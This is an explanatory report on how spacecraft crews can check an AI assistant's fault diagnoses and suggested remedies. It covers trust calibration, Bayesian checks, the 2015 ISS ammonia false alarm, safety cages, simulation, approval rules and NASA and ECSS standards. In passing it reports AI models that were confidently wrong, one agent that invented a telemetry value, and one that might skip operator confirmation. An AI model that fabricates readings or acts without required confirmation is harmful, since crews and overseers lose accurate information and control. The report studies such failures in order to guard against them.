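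The content of an explanation may matter more than its length. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of explanation with Daphne. Basic explanations described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, while advanced ones gave numbers and a detailed justification. People performed worse when the diagnosis was very uncertain, but the advanced explanations helped most in those cases, possibly because they showed how close the alternatives were. A fluent paragraph in favour of one answer hides that. The medical and spacecraft studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

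### Ignoring a system that cries wolf

The opposite error is to ignore a correct alarm or reject a correct diagnosis because the system has been wrong too often. Hundman and colleagues saw the beginning of this when a couple of false alarms put engineers off a new detector. The effect on safety is easy to underestimate, because an alarm helps only if someone looks into it:

faults people investigate = recall × share of alarms they check

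Suppose a crew can't tell which alarms are real before checking them. One detector finds 95% of faults but raises so many false alarms that the crew checks only one alarm in five, so they investigate 19% of faults. A second detector finds only 60% of faults, but the crew trusts it enough to check 90% of its alarms. They then investigate 54% of faults, so the less sensitive detector protects them better.

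In the life-support simulation, a single wrong diagnosis at the start of a session sharply lowered the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its initial level. At the ISS's average rate of urgent incidents, 20 correct diagnoses would take nearly 12 years. A Mars crew whose assistant made an early mistake would need simulated faults to rebuild their trust.

Lower trust did no visible harm in that experiment. The students who had seen the early failure kept using the assistant but checked it more thoroughly, opening 97% of the necessary displays compared with 92% for the others. They kept checking at that level even after their trust recovered. However, every diagnosis in between was correct, and a system that was wrong most of the time might have led them to stop using it.

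Over-trust and under-trust have to be weighed together. Suppose that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision and rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one. Then:

share of right decisions = *a* × (1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*)

Here *a* is the share of advice that is correct, *u* is the share of correct advice that the crew rejects, and *o* is the share of incorrect advice that it follows. The table shows three hypothetical crews whose assistant is correct 90% of the time.

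| Crew | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Checks carefully | 2% | 20% | 96% |
| Distrusts the assistant | 15% | 0% | 86.5% |

The distrustful crew never accepts a wrong diagnosis but makes more mistakes than the crew that accepts every diagnosis. The comparison changes if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice, as when a wrong repair vents coolant and a rejection wastes only ten minutes.

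Evidence that real crews trust an assistant too little is limited. ISS crews made little use of the laptop part of the software, even though it raised dozens of alerts, but their instructions had focused on the water analyser. They may have ignored the alerts because they doubted them, or because they didn't think slow laptops were worth their time.

### What crew members want from an assistant

In a 2025 survey, astronauts and participants in simulated missions on Earth favoured an assistant that works under human supervision (Anderson, 2026, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*). Anderson sent the survey to 123 people at NASA, of whom 27 began it and 25 completed it. Eight of the 27 had flown in space.

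Respondents could choose more than one role for AI in decisions. Sixteen chose collaboration between human and AI, 14 chose human decisions with AI as a tool, and none chose a fully autonomous AI. Most said they "somewhat trust" AI in high-stakes settings, and few trusted it fully. Nearly all wanted people to be able to override it at any time.

The survey also described four situations, from routine checks to a hole in the hull. People demanded more reliability in worse situations, and in one situation 92% wanted an AI that was right at least 99% of the time. They accepted more risk of failure in scientific experiments than in life support or navigation. Up to 84% wanted the AI's decisions to be fully explainable, although some noted that a full explanation may not be feasible in the moment.

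The station software got two of four diagnoses right, well short of that standard. Proving that an assistant meets it would take hundreds of cases diagnosed without a mistake, as calculated earlier for detectors.

Anderson calculates a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points. That figure assumes a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. The answers also describe what people intend to do, which may differ from what they would actually do. The students in the life-support simulation could reject any diagnosis and had clear instructions to check each one, yet some still confirmed the wrong one.

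All respondents said they would want to help develop and train an AI system they would fly with. During that work, engineers could show crews the system's missed alarms and wrong diagnoses before launch, and measure how many of these errors the crews catch.

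## How can a suggested diagnosis be checked?

To check a diagnosis, a crew needs an observation that the program hasn't already used and that would probably be different if the diagnosis were wrong. Flight controllers look for such observations by asking how long they have until the fault causes harm, what the next worst outcome is, whether one cause explains several signs, and which further cues would confirm the diagnosis. Vera lists these questions among the tasks that now depend on live contact with the crew.

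Mission control works out how fast a fault is getting worse and what could happen next before it knows the cause. *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) describes two serious faults on the space station, one in a cooling valve and one in a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Resolving them took between two weeks and two months, but in both cases mission control started on those two questions immediately.

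A hypothetical example shows how a crew could use the questions. On the way to Mars, the cabin's carbon dioxide reading is high. The assistant suggests a stuck valve in the scrubber, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. The main alternative is that the sensor has drifted and the carbon dioxide level is normal.

### How long until the fault causes harm

Station crews already work out one time to effect by hand. If the cabin leaks, they need to know when the air pressure will fall to 490 millimetres of mercury, below which some key equipment stops working. Tobias and McMillan (2023), in *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

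time left = (current pressure ÷ rate of fall) × ln(current pressure ÷ 490)

If the pressure is 760 and falls by 1 a minute, the crew has 334 minutes, or about five and a half hours. The station's computers do this calculation, and astronauts also learn to do it with a hand-held gauge, a watch and a printed chart. The two results come from different instruments, so a large difference between them would reveal a faulty reading or a mistake.

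The time left also depends on the vehicle's size. Tobias and McMillan compare the station with Orion, NASA's capsule for Moon missions, which has about 2% of the station's volume. A loss of air that would take six and a half hours on the station would take less than ten minutes on Orion, so a half-hour search for the cause makes sense only on the station.

For the carbon dioxide case, the crew can use a physical balance. Suppose that four people breathe out 4 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day into a cabin of 400 cubic metres, and that the scrubber has stopped completely:

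rise per hour = 4,000 g ÷ 24 ÷ 400 m³ = 0.42 g/m³

If the reading is 10 grams per cubic metre and the crew must act before it reaches 20, they have about 24 hours, which is enough time to make several checks and ask for help from Earth.

The same balance can be used to check the reading itself. If the reading jumped from 6 to 10 in ten minutes, 1,600 grams of carbon dioxide would have had to enter the cabin, nearly 60 times what four people breathe out in that time. A stuck valve couldn't cause such a jump, but a sensor fault could. A stopped fan could too, because the calculation assumes well-mixed air. NASA notes that there is no convection in weightlessness, so exhaled air may collect near a sensor if nothing moves it. If the same rise took ten hours, the balance would fit both a stuck valve and a slowly drifting sensor, and the crew would need another check.

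Engineers used a balance of this kind to find a real leak in one of the station's two external cooling loops. The loop lost ammonia between 2011 and 2017. *The International Space Station (ISS) Port 1 (P1) External Active Thermal Control* (Cowan, Bond and Metcalf, 2019) reports that engineers first detected the leak by tracking the decline in the loop's ammonia.

### The next worst outcome

A fault can do little harm by itself but leave the spacecraft exposed to the next one. NASA gives the example of a module with two cooling pumps, each on its own power supply. If one supply fails, its pump stops, and a fault in the other pump or its supply would then end all cooling. Controllers therefore get a cable ready to connect the idle pump to the working supply.

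The loss of a sensor can be just as dangerous, as trainee flight controllers learned in a simulation in April 2013. A computer in the station's US laboratory stopped reporting data. The missing readings included the level in an accumulator, a small tank that takes up changes in the volume of the cooling water. A falling level means that water is leaking out, while a rising level means that ammonia, which can kill the crew, is leaking in from the external cooling system.

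One trainee pointed out that the team had lost leak detection, but the team turned to other problems without restoring it and planned to leave the computer until the next day. The instructors then simulated an ammonia leak to show what the team had missed. No automatic alarm sounded, and the simulated crew pressed the alarm button only after smelling the ammonia, when it might already have been too late. The controllers couldn't tell which of the two external loops was leaking, so they vented both into space, which could not be undone.

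In *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*, McTigue, Panontin and colleagues use this exercise to design displays for crews with less expertise. Their sketches show which functions are lost when a computer fails and how the loss limits the crew's options. They say the designs still need testing, but a program could fairly easily do the underlying check by listing, for each missing channel, the faults that would no longer trigger an alarm.

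In the carbon dioxide case, the crew should ask this before they decide that the sensor has drifted and mute it. If the valve is stuck instead, muting the sensor removes the warning that the air is getting worse. The crew could use a hand-held monitor to provide that warning before they mute anything.

### One common cause or several faults

When several readings become abnormal together, a single fault is often a more likely explanation than several. Suppose the humidity and carbon dioxide readings jump at the same moment, and both sensors report through one computer. A fault in that computer could explain both jumps, whereas a stuck scrubber valve would explain only the carbon dioxide. If each sensor has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, both would fail on the same day only once in a million days. A computer fault that occurs once in 10,000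 days would be 100 times as likely.

Wu and Vera summarise an older account of troubleshooting that turns this comparison into a method. The troubleshooter lists causes that could produce the symptom, rejects those that can't account for all the observations, and then looks for a way to distinguish the rest. A second program could apply this method by searching for the best alternative to the assistant's diagnosis. It would show which readings each cause does and doesn't explain, and which further observation would distinguish the two.

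Station crews search for a hidden fire in a similar way. Tobias and McMillan explain that a fire behind a panel will probably damage equipment and trigger a failure message as well as the smoke alarm. The message narrows the search, but one failed unit can still leave several possible locations, depending on where it gets its power and what it supplies. The crew therefore samples the air at each location by pushing the probe of a hand-held analyser through a small port.

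### When a second sensor agrees

A confirming cue is a further observation that should be present if a diagnosis is right and absent if it is wrong. The less often a cue appears when the diagnosis is wrong, the more strongly it supports the diagnosis.

Suppose that, before any further check, sensor drift has a probability of 0.7 and a stuck valve 0.3. The crew looks at a second carbon dioxide sensor, and it also reads high. If the valve is stuck, the chance of this is 0.9. If the first sensor has drifted, the second would read high only by coincidence, with a chance of 0.05. Bayes' rule gives:

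probability of a stuck valve = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.89

But the sensors may share electronics, so one fault could push both readings up. If that raises the chance of agreement under drift to 0.5, the same calculation gives only 0.44, and drift is still the more likely cause.

| Source of the second reading | Chance that it is high if the first sensor has drifted | Chance that it is high if the valve is stuck | Resulting probability of a stuck valve |
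|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Sensor with shared electronics | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Same signal on another screen | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

Engineers can estimate the middle figure from the design and past failures. If 47% of drift faults begin in the shared electronics and always affect both sensors, and the rest make the sensors agree 5% of the time, the figure is about 0.5.

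If the sensors share electronics, the crew can inspect the valve. Suppose they would judge the valve stuck 95% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 2% of the time if it is wrong. Judging it stuck would then raise the probability that the diagnosis is right from 0.44 to 0.97. The inspection takes crew time, but there is enough time for it because the air won't become harmful for another day.

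A hand-held monitor is another good check because it shares no electronics or wiring with the fixed sensors. The station has separate hand-held instruments for carbon dioxide, ammonia, combustion products and oxygen. Tobias and McMillan describe a new unit that combines them all, so crews will have less equipment to collect in an emergency. However, one defect in the combined unit could affect every gas reading, so its readings are better for checking the fixed sensors than for checking each other.

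Crew sightings can also provide independent evidence. In 2013, astronaut Thomas Marshburn saw a sparkling spray outside the station and sent photos to Houston. Davidson College's *Astronauts Are Their Own—and Only—First Responders* (2021) reports that, as the crew called down, a flight controller saw the ammonia pressure drop in one of the cooling systems. Neither a sensor fault nor a trick of the light could have explained both the spray and the pressure drop.

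### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

Less than two years later, the station had an ammonia alarm that proved false. Water loops inside the station pick up heat and pass it to the ammonia loops outside through heat exchangers, which keep the two liquids apart. If a heat exchanger broke, high-pressure ammonia could enter the water loop and then the cabin.

At 2:49 a.m. Houston time on 14 January 2015, an alarm indicated an ammonia leak in a module called Node 2. NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers* describes the response. Software on the station turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules. The crew put on masks, moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, and closed the hatch behind them. They then tested the air there and found no ammonia. The test showed that the air in the Russian segment was safe to breathe, but it could not rule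 out a leak on the other side of the hatch.

CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015) describes a less orderly response. The telemetry was confusing, and controllers briefly called off the evacuation. They resumed it after seeing a slight rise in cabin pressure, which seemed to confirm that something was leaking in.

However, engineers later suspected that shutting down equipment in response to the alarm had caused the pressure rise, so it couldn't be treated as independent evidence. "It looked like a no-kidding pressure increase," the station's programme manager, Mike Suffredini, said that day, before explaining that it might have been a normal reaction to the shutdown. A crew checking an assistant's diagnosis could make the same mistake if the assistant or automatic protection has already changed the spacecraft's configuration.

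The best evidence against a leak came from comparing the readings with the physical effects of a leak. Ungar, Rankin and colleagues (2015), in *The January 2015 Repressurization of ISS ATCS Loop B*, explain that the measured volume in the water loop's accumulator jumped instantly by 15%, to 55.62%, which set off the alarm. A leak would have to be large to cause such a sudden change, and because the ammonia was at much higher pressure than the water, a large leak would have filled the accumulator completely.

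| Observation | Expected with a large leak | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulator volume | Rises to the maximum | Jumped to 55.62% |
| Water loop pressure | Jumps with the volume | No jump at that moment |
| Cabin pressure | Rises | Rose slightly, perhaps because of the shutdown |
| Air in the US segment | Contains ammonia | No ammonia found when the crew returned |

The second row is a strong check because the accumulator contains a cushion of gas, so any real change in water volume must change the pressure. Ungar and colleagues add that controllers noticed the loop pressure rising some time later, which led them to start the full leak procedure. That rise came too late to match the sudden jump in volume.

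Controllers also tested the idea directly. According to NASASpaceflight's *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (2015), they restarted the water loop to see its pressures. They could run it only for a limited time, because they had cut it off from the ammonia loop that normally cooled it and its temperature kept rising. They then switched one of the station's data computers off and on again, which restored the missing readings. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) attributes the alarm to a false indication from that computer.

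The last check was independent of the station's data system. Astronauts wearing masks entered the US segment at 2:06 p.m. and tested the air. According to these times, they had been out of the segment for a little over 11 hours, although the flight directors' account gives nine.

The true cause would probably not have been on a prepared list. NASA's flight directors write that engineers had not considered this kind of failure credible. An assistant given only the listed causes of an ammonia alarm could have ranked a real leak first with high confidence, but the absence of a pressure jump would still have contradicted that diagnosis.

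### Why the crew was right to act first

The crew was right to leave before anyone had confirmed a leak, even though there turned out to be none. Tobias and McMillan call an ammonia leak the least likely but potentially the most severe of the emergencies that station crews prepare for. The station cannot remove that much ammonia from its air. Astronauts therefore learn to treat any unexplained toxic-air alarm as an ammonia leak.

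The decision depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the leak is real, *H* the extra harm from waiting if it is, and *C* the cost of leaving if it isn't. Leaving at once is better when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If waiting during a real leak would do 10,000 times as much harm as a needless evacuation, the crew should leave even if only one leak alarm in 5,000 is real. A diagnosis of "false alarm" would therefore not justify staying, even if it were 99% likely to be correct.

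Barry Wilmore, the station's commander at the time, had reason to doubt the alarm, because several false fire alarms had sounded in the preceding days. He had reminded the crew that the next one could be real. When he saw the ammonia light, he first thought it couldn't be right, but he called for masks almost at once. Temporarily calling off the evacuation is harder to defend. The telemetry was only confusing at that point, and if the leak had been real, the pause could have exposed three people to a lethal gas.

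By acting before confirmation, the crew lost a day's work, and the cooling loop was ready to restart only four days after the alarm. The shutdown had left 18 litres of ammonia vapour in the loop. Refilling it could have pushed ammonia as cold as −30 °C into heat exchangers full of water, which can rupture if the water freezes, so a careless recovery from the false alarm might have caused a real leak. Acting before confirmation is easiest to justify for steps that are quick and easy to reverse, such as putting on a mask and closing a hatch.

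### Explanations, confidence figures and second models

An assistant's explanation adds no evidence if it only restates the readings behind the diagnosis. If the probability of a stuck valve is 0.3, it is still 0.3 after the assistant fluently explains why high carbon dioxide suggests one. In the medical studies described earlier, people who received wrong advice did worse when an explanation came with it.

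An explanation can still help if it includes a prediction the crew can check, such as "The valve is stuck, so its position sensor should read closed even though the scrubber has commanded it open." Showing the raw readings next to the explanation would also expose an invented value like the one from EUMETSAT's agent. But someone has to choose which readings to show. McTigue, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Content and Representation of Information Needed to Support Time-Constrained Problem Solving*, consider it neither feasible nor useful to put all of mission control's data on board.

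An assistant's stated confidence is useful only if it matches its record, so about nine in ten diagnoses given at 90% confidence should be right. The language models tested on ten invented anomalies were almost as confident when wrong as when right. If an assistant is right on 18 of 20 diagnoses given at 90% confidence, its true accuracy at that confidence is unlikely to be 70% or less. Urgent faults are too rare to provide that many cases quickly, so most would have to come from realistic simulations.

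A crew can become overconfident by counting the same evidence twice, even if the assistant's confidence figure is accurate. Suppose the assistant has already used the separate carbon dioxide sensor to reach a confidence of 0.89. If the crew treats that sensor's reading as new evidence, it will calculate 0.99. The assistant should list the readings it has used so that the crew can look for others.

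Asking a second model helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. Suppose two models each choose between a stuck valve and a drifted sensor, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If instead the second model repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes but is still right 80% of the time overall, both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 12%, so when they agree, they are right only 86% of the time.

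Shared mistakes are a practical concern, since the clock scenario misled two of the three language models. Two programs may also agree only because they received the same faulty reading, however differently they work.

Checking a result with a very different method can reveal an error that rerunning the first method would repeat. Before refilling the cooling loop after the 2015 alarm, engineers estimated how cold the metal in one heat exchanger would get. A detailed computer model gave a minimum above 15 °C, while a hand calculation gave 1.8 °C. Both were above freezing, so the team went ahead. Ungar and colleagues later found that the results differed mainly because the computer model divided the metal into small sections and reported the average temperature of the first one, but the coldest point was at that section's entrance.

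## How can a suggested remedy be checked before anyone carries it out?

Before carrying out a suggested remedy, a crew can trace it to an approved procedure, check it against the spacecraft's current state and the flight rules, and simulate it. After each step, they can compare the readings with what they expected. They need these checks even if the diagnosis is right, because a remedy also affects healthy equipment.

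Suppose a ship on its way to Mars has two power buses, A and B, each a supply line that feeds many devices. The current on bus A jumps, and the assistant diagnoses a short circuit and suggests switching off the bus. The crew has confirmed the short, which will damage nearby wiring in about an hour. But bus A also powers coolant pump 1, the only working pump since pump 2, which runs on bus B, broke down last week. Switching off bus A would stop the short, but it would also stop all cooling.

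### Procedures and their preconditions

If the assistant gives a procedure's number and revision, a conventional program can fetch that document and compare it with the suggestion. It can then flag any step the assistant added, dropped or changed.

The German agent for a simulated satellite, described earlier, has part of this protection. Campanelli and Hiebl instruct it to search the operating documents before it proposes a telecommand. They also require the operator's confirmation, but they enforce this at least partly by instructing the language model, which can fail to follow instructions. It would be safer if the program that transmits telecommands rejected any that an operator had not confirmed.

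An approved procedure can still be wrong for the moment. Its authors usually assumed that everything else was working. Gore, Vera and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture*, warn that crews with less help from the ground may fail to detect dangerous errors in procedures. In the example, the procedure for a shorted bus has three preconditions:

| Precondition | Current state | Met? |
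|---|---|---|
| Pump 2 is running | Off since last week | No |
| Bus B can supply another 20 amperes | 26 amperes to spare | Yes |
| Nobody needs medical equipment on bus A | Crew confirms | Yes |

A program can check the first two against telemetry, but it has to prompt the crew for the third. It should accept only fresh samples, because a program that carries the last value forward would still list pump 2 as running if the pump's status channel had stopped reporting when the pump failed.

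The preconditions may also omit a hidden connection. In its technical requirements for human-rating, NASA (2023) gives the example of backup systems whose power all runs through one conduit, so a single cut disables them all. If the wires of both buses share a duct, the short in bus A could also damage bus B.

Since pump 2 is not running, the crew changes the plan. They will switch off bus A and then run a cable from bus B to pump 1, which takes 20 minutes.

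### Flight rules and safety cages

Flight rules are limits and decisions that the mission team agrees on in advance, so that nobody has to debate them in an emergency. Suppose one rule requires at least one coolant pump to run whenever the electronics are on, with interruptions of up to 30 minutes allowed. A program can apply it like this:

block the plan if the electronics are on and no pump runs for more than 30 minutes

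The assistant's original suggestion breaks the rule because it never restarts a pump. The new plan passes, with an interruption of 20 minutes.

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) describes a design called a safety cage that uses rules of this kind. Engineers set a limit at which the system can still avoid a catastrophe, such as a temperature somewhat below the point of damage. Conventional software monitors that limit and intervenes by blocking a command or forcing a change, such as a switch to a backup. The cage must be tight enough to stop harmful remedies without blocking useful ones.

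One planned mission will use a safety cage when it approaches another spacecraft. Image-recognition software will estimate the distance, and a Kalman filter will calculate the range in which the estimate should lie. An estimate outside that range can trigger an alarm and a manoeuvre to avoid a collision. ECSS also cites a 2003 study of a "safety bag", a program that allows or blocks commands from autonomous software before a spacecraft executes them. Neither example includes figures for how many harmful commands the design stops.

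Rules cover only the hazards somebody foresaw. A program that checks each command separately can also miss a harmful combination, such as two commands that each switch off one of the two pumps. To catch these, it has to predict the state after every step and apply the rules to that state. ECSS notes that the path from an unsafe state to a safe one may pass through other unsafe states, as the new plan does during its 20 minutes without cooling.

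### A valid plan can still be wrong

Software can also check whether a plan's format lets the vehicle read and run it, but passing this check proves little. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, September 2026) describes an experiment that shows this. It simulated an underwater vehicle whose centre of gravity shifts forward, which pushes its nose down. Language models had to diagnose the fault and write a new mission plan.

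The vehicle's tail fin can correct a shift of 5 millimetres but not one of 5 centimetres, so the right decision is to continue after the smaller shift and to drop a weight and float up after the larger one. The table shows how often each model made the right decision, with 30 trials for each combination of shift and mission phase.

| Model | True cause among its top three | Small shift, level / diving | Large shift, level / diving |
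|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85–90% | 93% / 90% | 100% / 33% |
| gpt-oss | 10–28% | 53% / 27% | 93% / 80% |
| Nemotron Nano | 60–78% | 3% / 7% | 97% / 83% |
| Gemma 4 | 30–42% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

GPT-5.5 was the best at diagnosis, but in about 20 of the 30 trials with a large shift during the dive, it chose to continue even though the fin could no longer control the vehicle. A diving vehicle normally points its nose down, which partly hid the fault. Gemma 4 aborted every time, so it was right in every dangerous case, often without identifying the cause, but it also ended every mission that the vehicle could have completed.

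All these plans had passed the check before the simulator ran them. Halba and colleagues call it a format check in one passage and a check of "syntax and safety" in another, but explain only the syntax part. A physics check could have stopped the wrong plans, because the large shift was 25% more than the fin could correct during the dive. A real vehicle has no sensor for the shift, but its software can detect that the fin has reached its stop and the nose is still too low.

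The experiment covered one type of fault and gave the models one attempt per trial, and stronger models than GPT-5.5 have appeared since. However, the difference between a valid plan and a safe one doesn't depend on which model is used.

### Simulating from the current state

To simulate a remedy, software copies the latest telemetry into a model of the ship, applies each step and calculates the effects. A simple model is enough for the 20 minutes without cooling:

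warming per second = heat produced ÷ heat capacity

Suppose the electronics produce 1,500 watts, and it takes 150,000 joules to warm them and the coolant by one degree. They then warm by 0.01 degrees a second, or 0.6 degrees a minute. Starting at 25 degrees, they reach 37 when the cable is ready, well below their limit of 55. Under the assistant's original suggestion, they would reach 55 degrees after 50 minutes.

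The result depends on the starting state. If the simulator started from the ship's usual configuration, pump 2 would keep running and the electronics would not overheat.

The model may also be wrong. The figure of 150,000 joules assumes the heat spreads through all the coolant, but the coolant doesn't move unless a pump is running. If only a third of that capacity is close enough to absorb the heat, the electronics warm by 1.8 degrees a minute and pass their limit after 17 minutes, before the cable is ready. If the assistant used the same simulator to find its remedy, the check would repeat the mistake and appear to confirm the plan.

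A separate calculation with pessimistic figures gives some protection. In this case it leads to a better plan, in which the crew first switches off half the electronics. That halves the heat, so the temperature reaches only 43 degrees even with the smaller heat capacity. ECSS advises "Do not mitigate ML with more ML" and recommends conventional algorithms or physical models for such comparisons.

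Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have built simulation into a spacewalk assistant called RASAGE. According to *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations*, it retrieves procedures and flight rules with their sources, then uses fixed models of the astronaut's body, the surroundings and the vehicle to judge whether a plan is feasible. The researchers applied this approach to a reconstruction of Apollo 14's moonwalks and report that it reproduced key functions of mission control, but they give no count of harmful plans that the simulation caught.

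The group also tested language models on more than 600 spacewalk tasks. The models were good at finding procedures but much worse at planning several steps and handling contingencies. Simulation is therefore most useful when no procedure fits and the assistant has to plan the steps itself.

### Can the crew undo it?

A remedy is safer to try if the crew can undo it, but they also have to check that they will still be able to undo it after carrying it out. For example, if the switch for bus A gets its power from bus A, the crew can't turn the bus back on by telecommand once they have switched it off.

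| Step | Way back |
|---|---|
| Switch off half of the electronics | Switch them on again, within minutes |
| Switch off bus A | Switch it on again, if the switch has another power source, and restart its computers |
| Connect pump 1 to bus B | Unplug the cable, unless bus B is already damaged |
| Vent coolant into space | None |

The third step is dangerous because the short could be inside pump 1. Connecting the pump to bus B would then carry the fault to the only healthy bus. The crew can guard against this by measuring the pump's electrical resistance before connecting it.

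NASA notes that if the equipment can't recover from a fault, isolating the fault must be enough to prevent a catastrophe. For example, if bus A stays off for good, bus B has to keep the crew alive for the rest of the trip.

### What to expect after each step

The crew needs to know what reading should follow each step, how soon, and what to do if it doesn't appear. A monitoring program can compare the telemetry with a table like this one:

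| Step | Expected | Stop if | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Switch off half of the electronics | Heat falls to 750 watts within a minute | It stays above 1,000 watts | Find out what is still on |
| 2. Switch off bus A | Its current falls to zero within two seconds | Current continues | Open the breaker nearer the power source |
| 3. Unplug pump 1 and measure its resistance | Normal value | Almost zero | Leave it unplugged and shut down the remaining electronics |
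| 4. Connect pump 1 to bus B and start it | Normal flow within a minute | Bus B's current jumps too far, or the electronics reach 50 degrees | Unplug the pump and shut down the remaining electronics |

Each response in the last column has to lead towards a state in which the ship can wait safely, because the crew can't always stop and leave things as they are. After step 2, for example, nothing cools the electronics, so they would overheat if the crew paused there.

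Controllers on the ground already work this way. After the false ammonia alarm, for example, they restarted the station's water loop and watched its pressures. ESA has applied the idea to atomic clocks at its ground stations. Policella, Martinez and colleagues (2025) report in *Innovating Space Operations with AI* that managers wanted a tool that records each maintenance action and then keeps monitoring the data to see whether the action solved the problem.

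An expected reading can appear for the wrong reason. In step 2, the electric current reading would fall to zero if the switch opened, but also if the current sensor lost power. A matching drop in the total output of the ship's power source would show that the switch had opened. Monitoring also misses harm that appears later, such as a water pipe freezing after losing its heater.

### Who must approve

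Whether Earth can approve a remedy depends on the time to effect. Ground controllers can answer in time if:

round-trip delay + Earth's decision time + time to carry out the remedy < time to effect

The time to effect is an estimate, so the crew should use the shortest plausible value. Reversibility then determines how much approval a step needs:

1. The crew can take a low-risk step that is quick to undo without waiting, and tell Earth about it.
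2. Earth approves steps that are risky or hard to undo, if it can answer in time.
3. If Earth can't answer in time, two crew members approve such a step after checking it separately. One of them should work from the procedure and the raw readings without seeing the assistant's advice.
4. If even the crew can't respond in time, software or trained crew members carry out a response that people approved in advance.

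The table applies the rule at a round-trip delay of 40 minutes. The other times are invented.

| | Slow air leak | Failing coolant pump | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to effect | 5 days | 60 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Delay, decision and work | 40 min + 6 h + 2 h | 40 + 15 + 20 = 75 min | Over 40 min |
| Who approves | Earth | Two crew members | Approved in advance |

For the leak, the crew can close a hatch at once because they can reopen it. They wait for Earth's approval before applying a sealant they can't remove.

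For the pump, the crew can take a reversible step that gives Earth time to approve the repair, so the crew doesn't have to decide alone. If they switch off half of the electronics, the rest take about twice as long to overheat, which raises the time to effect from 60 to about 120 minutes.

In a fire, software stops the fans and cuts power to the affected area while the crew puts on masks. Emptying a fire extinguisher can't be undone, but waiting for approval would do more harm.

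### What NASA and European standards require

NASA requires crewed spacecraft to let the crew override high-level software control, including automatic aborts and configuration changes, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. Software can still act without prior approval in some cases. During launch, for example, the spacecraft must start an abort automatically if it detects an impending catastrophic failure.

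Other requirements in the same standard also affect how a crew can use an assistant:

- The spacecraft must withstand at least one accidental action by an operator, on board or on Earth, even after any single system failure.
- It must have a way to limit the harm if critical software behaves dangerously, because NASA considers it very difficult to prove that complex software never will.
- Functions that keep the crew alive must not depend on communication with Earth.

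The first requirement concerns slips, such as pressing the wrong switch, and may not protect a crew that acts deliberately on wrong advice. The second could apply to an assistant that only gives advice, because NASA's definition of critical software includes any software whose behaviour could lead to a catastrophe.

In its Software Engineering Handbook, NASA extends the third point and requires that life-critical functions not depend on crew intervention either. Designers should consider that the crew may be absent or incapacitated. A life support system that stops unless an astronaut clicks "Confirm" would not comply, because the astronaut might be asleep.

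*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) contains NASA's separate rules for deep-space systems other than the Orion capsule, its rocket and its ground systems. Every binding requirement needs a method of verification. NASA certifies a design for defined types of mission, and certifies it again after a substantial change or if something such as an in-flight anomaly reveals a gap that raises the risk. Retraining an assistant during a mission might count as a substantial change. NASA's list of evidence for software certification includes tests of the override functions and a comparison of how long crew procedures take with how long a fault takes to have its effect.

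Europe has guidance on machine learning in space but no binding requirements yet. ECSS says its existing software quality rules don't suit learning systems, so engineers can't use them to verify machine learning for critical applications. Its handbook recommends at least analyzing how each module could fail and what would follow. For anomaly detection and for command and control, the safety cage should normally run in step with the machine learning. ECSS lists a human veto as one optional protection.

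The handbook doesn't cover software in category A, the most critical. Software is in this category if its failure could kill someone and nothing else is in place to prevent that. It drops to category B if suitable hardware, other software or an operational procedure provides protection. Any software that provides this protection is then in category A itself, so the handbook doesn't cover building it with machine learning.

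An assistant that advises on life support could therefore fall into category B because a crew procedure requires people to check its advice. This safeguard relies heavily on those people, and the life-support experiment with students showed that telling people to check does not always prevent mistakes.

The handbook may soon include more on verification. KP Labs and Airbus are working with ESA on methods that could extend the handbook, and one of their three test cases is anomaly detection in satellite telemetry.

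### When the crew has no time for checks

All these checks take time, and a crew in an emergency may have little. Software can check a remedy against documents, preconditions and rules within seconds. If a simulation takes two minutes and the crew needs ten to read and discuss the results, checking uses about 12 of the 60 minutes before the short damages the wiring. If a fault does harm in five minutes, the crew doesn't have time for both the simulation and the discussion.

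A check is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. If 5% of suggested remedies are harmful and a check catches 80% of those, it prevents a harmful remedy in 4% of cases. The check is then worthwhile if the delay does less than 4% as much harm as a harmful remedy would, which is likely for a slow leak but unlikely for a fire.

Crews and software can do much of the checking beforehand. When pump 2 broke down, software could have simulated the loss of each bus and marked the procedure for bus A as unsafe. The crew would then have had a week to prepare and test the cable.

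Repeating such simulations after every real failure takes much less computing time than simulating all combinations of failures before launch. Suppose a ship has eight buses and 30 other units that could be out of service. Simulating the loss of each bus with every possible pair of those units out of service takes 8 × 435 = 3,480 runs, or nearly five days at two minutes per run. Once a particular unit has failed, simulating the loss of each bus takes only eight runs, or 16 minutes.

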